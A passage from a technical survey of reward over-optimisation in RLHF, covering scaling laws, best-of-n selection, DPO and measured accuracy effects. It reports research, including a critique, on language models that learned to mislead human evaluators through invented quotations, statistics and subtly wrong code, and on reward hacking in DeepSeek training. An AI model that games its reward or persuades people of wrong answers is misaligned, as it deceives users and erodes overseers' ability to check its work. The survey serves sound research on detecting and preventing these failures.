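where $p$ is the reference model's accuracy and $a$ is the reward for correctness. With $p = 0.6$ and $a = 1$, accuracy rises to 80%, 92% and 99% as $\beta$ falls to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Any positive $a$ raises accuracy, however large the reward for style. If developers fix the KL divergence instead of $\beta$, style uses up part of the allowance and accuracy rises more slowly.

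This result holds only if style and correctness are independent in the reference model and their rewards are additive. If the score is capped at 2 points, persuasive answers get the same score whether they are right or wrong. As $\beta$ shrinks, accuracy then rises to about 74% before falling back towards 60%.

Even if the reward model's errors are independent of true quality, optimisation may fail to improve quality when the errors are occasionally enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that when the two are independent and both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach any average reward while staying almost identical to the reference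 model and gaining no quality. It does this by producing responses with huge errors slightly more often, which adds little KL divergence because the reference model already produces them occasionally.

Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two public reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points and required 13 nats of KL divergence. These results make the extreme failure unlikely for those reward models. Ordinary over-optimisation remains possible, because errors probably depend on quality, as the researchers acknowledge.

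### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall of true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

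They expressed the gain in gold score, $R$, as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d).$$

Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance and $\gamma$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, the score declines more gradually and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

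The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score, so the same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation in each method.

Larger reward models resisted over-optimisation better. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\gamma$ fell as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times brought none. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its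 gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with different KL penalties had the same gold score at any given KL divergence, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Similarly, in the three-response example, $\beta$ determines how far the policy moves along a path, but not the path itself.

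They also considered whether random noise in the proxy could explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for high noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. With equal variance in the gold score and the noise, each extra proxy point would add half a gold point. Because the gold score did fall, they attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which patterns such as "longer is better" no longer hold.

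### What a gold reward model can show about answer keys

The gold model labels the comparisons and also grades the policy, so the proxy's training labels are right by definition. The gap between the proxy and gold scores must come from fitting a smaller network to limited data and then optimising the policy against its scores. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even when annotators make no mistakes.

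The setup cannot show what happens to accuracy. Suppose the gold model gives 2 points to the persuasive wrong answer in the example, and the proxy copies it perfectly. The gold score then rises all the way to $\beta = 0.25$, where accuracy is 18%. A developer who stopped training when the gold score peaked could already be well past the peak in accuracy. Gao and colleagues describe the main limitation of their work as leaving out this kind of mismatch between the labels and what people want.

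In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a related test by Anthropic. Researchers split their preference data in half, trained a preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored the policy with both. This can reveal errors specific to one model, but a bias present throughout the data would affect both models and leave no gap between their scores.

Lambert also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy can still get high scores from the reward model on new prompts. Testing on held-out prompts therefore exposes the problem only if the responses are graded against something other than the reward model, such as an answer key.

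### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

The 2022 work found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they find that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

Their theory treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $m$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average when $m$ is large. Ranking $m$ responses by comparing every pair takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, so $M$ comparisons can rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. Once the policy reliably picks the best response that the data can identify, a larger KL budget lets it move further from the reference policy but adds no information about which responses are good.

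The earlier formulas describe a peak for a given reward model, whereas the new one shows how the KL budget should grow with the dataset. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should grow by only about 2.3 nats. The gain from more data is also small, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

In the experiments, the gold model labelled comparisons for proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to $\sqrt{\log M}$ to distinguish the two, but the results for the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

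Aouad and colleagues simulated optimisation by selecting or reweighting stored responses, without training a policy. Their formula describes the best attainable gain, so it is little help in predicting how steeply the gold reward falls after its peak. It also cannot apply unchanged when responses are graded against an answer key, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The decline still appears in recent training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rubric rewards, which grade a response against a list of written criteria. In a run on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores on a separate health benchmark rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

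### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO fits an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, to people's choices instead of training a separate reward model. This expression comes from rearranging the closed-form optimum. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation still occurs by training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

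With all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under a loose KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest models over-optimised most. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, perhaps because its loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the two responses, so widening the margin further does not reduce it.

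The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for that particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that are missing from the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% meet this condition, as do 1%, 1% and 98%. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while almost always giving the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside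 the data, while the sequences in the comparison became less likely.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training does not always prevent a decline. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing using online DPO, in which a judge model repeatedly chooses between new pairs of responses from the current policy. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold evaluator, and results were reported as Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. With one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

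### Choosing among too many answers

Best-of-n sampling shows the same effect without any training. In the three-response example, it returns a correct answer with probability $0.95^n - 0.35^n$, which is the chance that the n samples include at least one correct answer and no persuasive wrong one. Accuracy rises from 60% with one sample to 81% with three, then falls to 60% with ten and 4% with 64. It rises at first because extra samples make it more likely that at least one is correct, and falls later because a persuasive wrong answer becomes almost certain to appear.

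Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found a much milder version of this pattern on a task with a real answer key. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the training problems in their new GSM8K dataset, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and marked each solution by whether its final answer matched the key. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks. On test problems, the system generated many solutions and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

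Ranking solutions with a verifier improved results by about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. But with the 6-billion-parameter verifier, the share of problems solved rose only until the system ranked about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that small verifiers worked well with large solution-writing models, and take this as a sign that verifiers may rely on coarse cues instead of checking each step.

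The verifier learned from the answer key, so human preferences cannot explain the decline. A learned approximation of correctness can fail when it is used to select among many candidates, even if its training labels are almost all correct. The number of candidates at which this happens varies. *V-STaR* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter verifier stayed ahead of a simple majority vote on GSM8K, though its lead narrowed slightly beyond 64 candidates.

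Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, repeated the test with general reward models and up to 8,192 samples per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K, selection with the weakest reward model, OASST, lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with Phi-3-Mini's own average. Selection from the same number of samples with the largest reward model, ARMO-RM, raised accuracy by 13.1%. The number of samples that can be ranked without lowering accuracy therefore depends heavily on the reward model.

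Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling can fail in this way even when a reward model's average error on the reference model's responses is small. Rare responses hardly affect that average, but a large sample will contain some. Their alternative weights responses in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially as in the closed-form optimum, so extreme scores have less influence. With a well-chosen penalty strength, this method turned the 5.6% loss with OASST into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With ARMO-RM, it did no better than ordinary best-of-n sampling, at 12.4% against 13.1%.

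## Measured effects on tasks with answer keys

In theory, accuracy can rise, fall or stay the same under preference training, depending on how the reward model scores right and wrong answers. The most detailed experiment is by Wen and colleagues, who checked models' outputs against an answer key before and after RLHF and asked people to judge the same outputs. Other researchers have since found serious faults in its set-up. DeepSeek and OpenAI have published less detailed measurements from much larger models.

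### Approval without accuracy

Wen and colleagues used a reading-comprehension task and a programming task. The first came from the QuALITY benchmark, whose passages are about 5,000 tokens long. They reduced each question's four answer options to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second came from the APPS benchmark and required the model to write a Python program.

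The starting policies were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, fine-tuned on 531 answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on 2,148 correct programs. The researchers then trained both with PPO. For the reading questions, they used either a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, or a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

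The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming task had ten evaluators, all students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had originally hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dismissed those who did poorly in a trial round, for example by agreeing blindly with the model. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written an output. The researchers counted a verdict as approval if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that the output was correct.

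| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up with a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

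The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it missed could not affect the comparison. The sampling plan provided about 100 such questions per run. If each output received one independent judgement, the margin of error on each rise is about 13 percentage points. All three rises exceed this margin, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

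Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced these results. Paired t-tests on each evaluator's change in error rate gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is the weakest because it depends on ten people.

Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the starting model's. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models. They spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model and 540 on programs from the starting model, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs.

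After the model was trained on human preferences, more evaluators accepted wrong answers to the reading questions with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged confidence ratings of 50%, so these figures only roughly reflect what evaluators believed.

### How the wrong answers changed

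Both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence on the reading questions. The starting model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. In one case it began by defending one option and ended defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for its choice. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each tactic was.

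Wen and colleagues also found that the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. These programs were also less likely to contain obvious mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, which evaluators tended to look for first.

In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but it was easier to reject because its error was in a clearly separated function.

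Wen and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have learned to predict the tests people write. Another possible explanation, which is simpler, is that it learned only to get easy cases right. Training rewarded programs that handled the two easiest inputs, and evaluators in a hurry also tried easy inputs, so such a model would pass both kinds of test without having learned anything about people.

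The researchers also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and an earlier probe detected that model's flawed code with a score of 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. But an improved version of the probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

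### Training on the correct answers

As a control, the researchers trained the policies on correctness, rewarding an answer only if it matched the key and a program only if it passed all its APPS tests. Evaluators then judged 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the flawed rewards. They became more confident and better calibrated about the programs, but they chose "unsure" more often on the reading questions, because the reward gave the model no incentive to explain itself well.

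The control makes it unlikely that a broken optimiser caused the original result. It also shows that training can make a model more accurate without raising approval much, so a developer who relied on approval would have underestimated the improvement.

### What the policy and the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the earlier paper's published code. On the reading task with the general reward model, they reproduced the rise in reward and the slight fall in accuracy. But the trained policy gave the same letter on about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

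The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified 88.6% of training passages and 86.4% of validation passages as insufficient. A policy that answered the other 13.6% of validation questions perfectly and guessed the rest would score about 57% (0.136 + 0.864 × 0.5), unless the wording of the questions gave some answers away. The original policy scored about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, so it was close to chance throughout and had little room to improve.

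The reward models had even less information, because they scored each answer and argument without seeing any of the passage. In the two-feature reward $r = ac + bs$, this amounts to setting the weight on correctness, $a$, close to zero. If style and correctness are independent in the starting model, optimisation then leaves accuracy unchanged and makes persuasive writing more common in both right and wrong answers, which is close to what Wen and colleagues measured.

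Xu (2025) offers a more general account in *The Policy Cliff*. When several responses have nearly equal rewards, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to another. Xu uses this to explain Wen and colleagues' experiment as a shift from truthful to misleading responses, but accuracy in that experiment hardly changed, so the shift was mostly from unconvincing wrong answers to convincing ones.

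To test the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B to handle the longer inputs, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. Some of this gain probably came from learning the required format, because accuracy on their training curves began at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, the run is a clear case of a model becoming more accurate by optimising a preference-based reward.

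Chandna and colleagues then shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model, while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. They conclude that reward hacking had disappeared, because they define it as a rise in the proxy reward with a fall in correctness. The run still counts as hacking under Wen and colleagues' broader definition, since the reward rose and accuracy hardly changed.

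In this comparison, restoring the full text explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but the small decline in the original run depended on either the older model or the prompts. This conflicts with the critics' own statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking. Each run needed eight large GPUs for about three days, and the critics did not test the changes of model and prompts separately.

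In a reply published with the forum version of the critique, the original researchers defend the missing text as a design choice meant to imitate judges who lack the time to check a long document. They also point out that popular training software often shortens inputs. The argument about time has some force, since reading a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour and the evaluators had three minutes. But the evaluators could still search the passage for a quotation, while the reward models could not check anything. The original paper also described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention that the reward models never saw the passages.

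The programming experiment has a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training.

A bigger limitation of the programming result is that its reward was two simple tests, so it is evidence about weak tests rather than about a reward model trained on preferences. The tests agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another, but a learned reward model could have made different mistakes.

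The experiment therefore supports only the claim that training on a reward that carries almost no information about correctness can make wrong answers more convincing to people who have little time to check them. The paper's title suggests a broader claim. The experiment does not show how often this happens when the reward model has access to the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is also unclear whether their more accurate policy's errors would be easier or harder for people to spot.

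### A helpfulness score that rose as programming got worse

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides a second measurement, from the training of a large reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. The company used fixed rules to reward correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic, and trained a reward model to score helpfulness on general requests, such as writing tasks.

DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, supplied the preferences in place of people. It judged each pair of responses four times, with the order randomised. The developers averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also made sure that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. This left 66,000 pairs, none of which involved a reasoning problem.

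These precautions did not prevent over-optimisation. In a run described in the supplement, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming-contest problems from Codeforces declined. The developers present this as reward hacking and attribute it to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. A graph shows both trends, but the text gives no exact figures.

The mechanism may differ from the one in the reading experiment, where the reward model scored answers to the same kind of question that the researchers later used to measure accuracy. In DeepSeek's final procedure, the helpfulness model scored only general requests. If the same was true of the failed run, programming would have suffered as a side effect, because training on general requests changed weights that the model also used for programming. The policy could not have raised its reward by writing persuasive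 but faulty contest programs, since the reward model would not have scored any.

In response, the developers added general requests and preference rewards only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. Rule-based rewards for reasoning problems continued throughout. The following results compare the model before and after the whole stage.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
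|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, judged by a model) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (win rate, judged by a model) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, English) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA (obscure facts, Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

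The largest gains were on the two benchmarks that measure a judge's preferences. Scores on tasks with answer keys mostly rose or stayed level, although scores on Chinese factual questions fell by 3.2 points. The table does not separate the effect of the preference reward from that of the correctness rewards, which were active for more than four times as many steps. It does show that mathematics and programming scores can improve when training includes a limited amount of preference reward.

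DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the project's first model, was trained with rule-based rewards alone and scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics competition. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.8%. Comparing only these two models is misleading, because the score had already dropped to 58.0% in an intermediate model before DeepSeek introduced preference rewards, and later stages recovered much of the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the intermediate model's weaker reasoning to the small set of example solutions used to start its training.

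The models also sometimes mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of reasoning, so the developers added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics results about the same, but slightly lowered programming results. The developers knowingly accepted this loss because people find the text easier to read, which makes it a trade-off rather than a case of reward hacking.

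### Losses outside the training prompts

OpenAI had seen similar side effects in 2022 with InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Yet RLHF without any countermeasure lowered results on SQuAD, DROP, French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

After the researchers mixed text-prediction training back in, the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD.

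One likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on training prompts. Those prompts resembled customers' requests, so the penalty did little to directly constrain how the model answered benchmark questions. The text-prediction data covered a much wider range of writing.

Part of the decline may also have come from how the benchmarks score answers. SQuAD and DROP compare the words of a response with those of a short reference answer. If the reference is "1912" and the model writes "The ship sank in 1912," the answer is right, but the extra words lower its score. Preference training that encourages full sentences could therefore reduce the benchmark score without making the model worse at finding the answer. The score alone doesn't show how much of the decline this caused.

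The same training that damaged one kind of correctness generally improved truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most of the RLHF models gave truthful and informative answers slightly more often than GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the RLHF models tended to avoid false statements but give less information. They also invented facts less often than GPT-3 in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should come from a supplied text.

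These results are from 2022, and the later measurements do not show a general decline on benchmarks. For example, DeepSeek's score on DROP rose from 88.7 to 92.2 in its last training stage. However, that stage included rewards for correct answers, which InstructGPT's reinforcement learning did not.

### Steady exam results and worse calibration

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams before and after RLHF, and accuracy hardly changed. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, according to the company's 2023 technical report on the model. An average can hide gains on some exams and losses on others, but there was no sign of a broad decline.

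Calibration did get worse. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups by the probability that the model gave them, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ their average probability. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy thus grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

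The closed-form solution of the RLHF objective shows how a model can become overconfident without any change in its exam results. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, gives its favoured option a 70% probability each time, and is right on 70 of them. A reward model then scores the favoured option one point higher on every question, whether or not it is right. With $\beta = 0.5$, optimisation multiplies the odds of the favoured option by $e^2$, raising its probability from 70% to 94.5%. If the exam counts only the most probable option, the model still gets 70 questions right, but its confidence is now 24.5 points too high. OpenAI did not establish that this was the cause in GPT-4.

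More recent evidence suggests the effect depends on the reward. In the 2026 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, preference training made the policy more confident only when they added a length penalty. They measured the confidence the model expressed in its answers, whereas OpenAI measured the probabilities assigned to the answer options, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Telling the outcomes apart

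Accuracy fell in DeepSeek's failed run and on several benchmarks in the InstructGPT work. A developer can detect such a drop by testing saved copies of the policy on questions with known answers, including tasks the reward model never scores. If an earlier copy was more accurate, the developer can return to it, shorten the preference stage as DeepSeek did, or mix in other training data.

In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, accuracy stalled while human approval rose. Such a run would look successful from human ratings alone, so the developer has to compare people's judgments with the answer key on the same outputs. Stopping earlier would have made the errors easier to spot but would not have produced a more accurate model, because the model was never much better than guessing during the run. Accuracy improved only when the reward contained information about which answers were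 right.

GPT-4's accuracy held while its calibration worsened, a change that neither an exam score nor an approval rate would show. Worse calibration matters to users who rely on a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. It can also be the easiest damage to repair, because developers can rescale the probabilities after training without changing which option comes first. In the two-option example, dividing the log-odds by about 3.4 lowers the model's confidence from 94.5% back to 70%, and the model still gets the same 70 questions right.

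## Why a better-scoring reward model need not give a more accurate model

To catch bad reward models before using them in training, developers usually measure the share of held-out comparisons that each model ranks correctly. RewardBench, the most widely used public test of this kind, has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning.

The percentage of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly leaves out much of what matters in training. The test responses usually come from a mix of other models, so they may be unlike anything the policy writes. Every pair counts equally, however likely the policy is to produce such responses. The percentage also ignores how far apart the two scores are. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, even when such errors are too rare to affect the average.

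### Equal scores, opposite results

*R-Align* compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. These are language models that write a rationale before choosing a response. They scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average benchmark score kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

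The researchers attribute this mismatch to reward models making the right choice for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an unsound rationale, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the reward models they tested, ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained policy's average score at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter measure that also requires a sound rationale correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

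That average mixes tests with answer keys and tests scored by a model's preferences. In the published results for six reward models, the two kinds of score moved in opposite directions. All six reward models raised the policy's scores on WildBench and Arena-Hard, where another model judges the responses, but lowered its average on four mathematics, science and programming benchmarks from 64.2 to between 59.5 and 63.4. Across the six, the stricter measure correlates at 0.90 with the overall average but only 0.56 with the average of the four benchmarks. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but a measure that predicts general improvement may predict correctness much less well.

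### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. The researchers used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, and trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, all based on Longformer, a network designed for long texts. Varying the amount of training gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of the T5 language model with PPO. For each quality, the best policy came from a reward model with accuracy in the middle of the range.

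Three other learned reward models, rather than an answer key, were used to judge which policy was best. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely above that of the best reward model under test. A policy could therefore rank first by exploiting errors in the model that graded it. A policy trained with a moderately accurate reward model could also rank first by chance. If ten reward models produced equally good policies, the policy trained with the most accurate one would rank first only one time in ten.

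Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, and that the reward models that train the best language models give rewards better suited to the task. But their measurements follow no single pattern. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best language model gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable ones for factuality. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the most accurate reward model is always the best choice, but it is weak evidence that moderate accuracy is itself an advantage.

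### How much accuracy predicts

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the relationship on a larger scale. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the "golden" reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings.

For each pairing, they wanted to know the policy regret, which is the performance lost by optimising the proxy instead of the golden reward. They estimated it with the ratio

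$$\frac{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)},$$

where $J_{\text{gold}}$ is the average golden reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ the policies optimised against each reward with the same settings. A ratio of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing. A ratio of 0 means that the policy gained nothing, and a negative ratio means that it got worse.

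The table gives rank correlations between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio. The code and mathematics rows use accuracy and performance on those prompts alone.

| Prompts | Best-of-n sampling | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |

A reward model's accuracy helps predict the result of best-of-n sampling, but in mathematics it barely predicts the result of PPO. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO because they all change the same weights. Even over all prompts, reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different regrets.

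Drawing the test responses from the policy's own starting model did not reliably help, which suggests that using other models' outputs was not the whole problem. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs contained a middling and a poor response for best-of-n sampling, but a very good and a middling response for PPO, probably because PPO pushed the policy further towards high-scoring responses. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

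Accuracy would tell a developer everything in the simple case that Gao and colleagues considered, where the proxy is the golden reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the golden reward is also normally distributed and each extra point of proxy reward brings $d$ points of golden reward, the share of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d},$$

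where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. At 75% accuracy, half of each proxy point is real improvement, and at 90% accuracy, about nine-tenths is. Wen, Lou and colleagues computed this curve numerically and found that many of their pairings did not lie on it. With one golden model, the golden reward hardly fell under heavy optimisation. With another, it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some with similar accuracy. Their golden rewards were learned models too, so the experiment measures faithfulness to a reward model and not to an answer key.

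### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of the gap by reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses a policy actually writes. For a prompt $x$, it is

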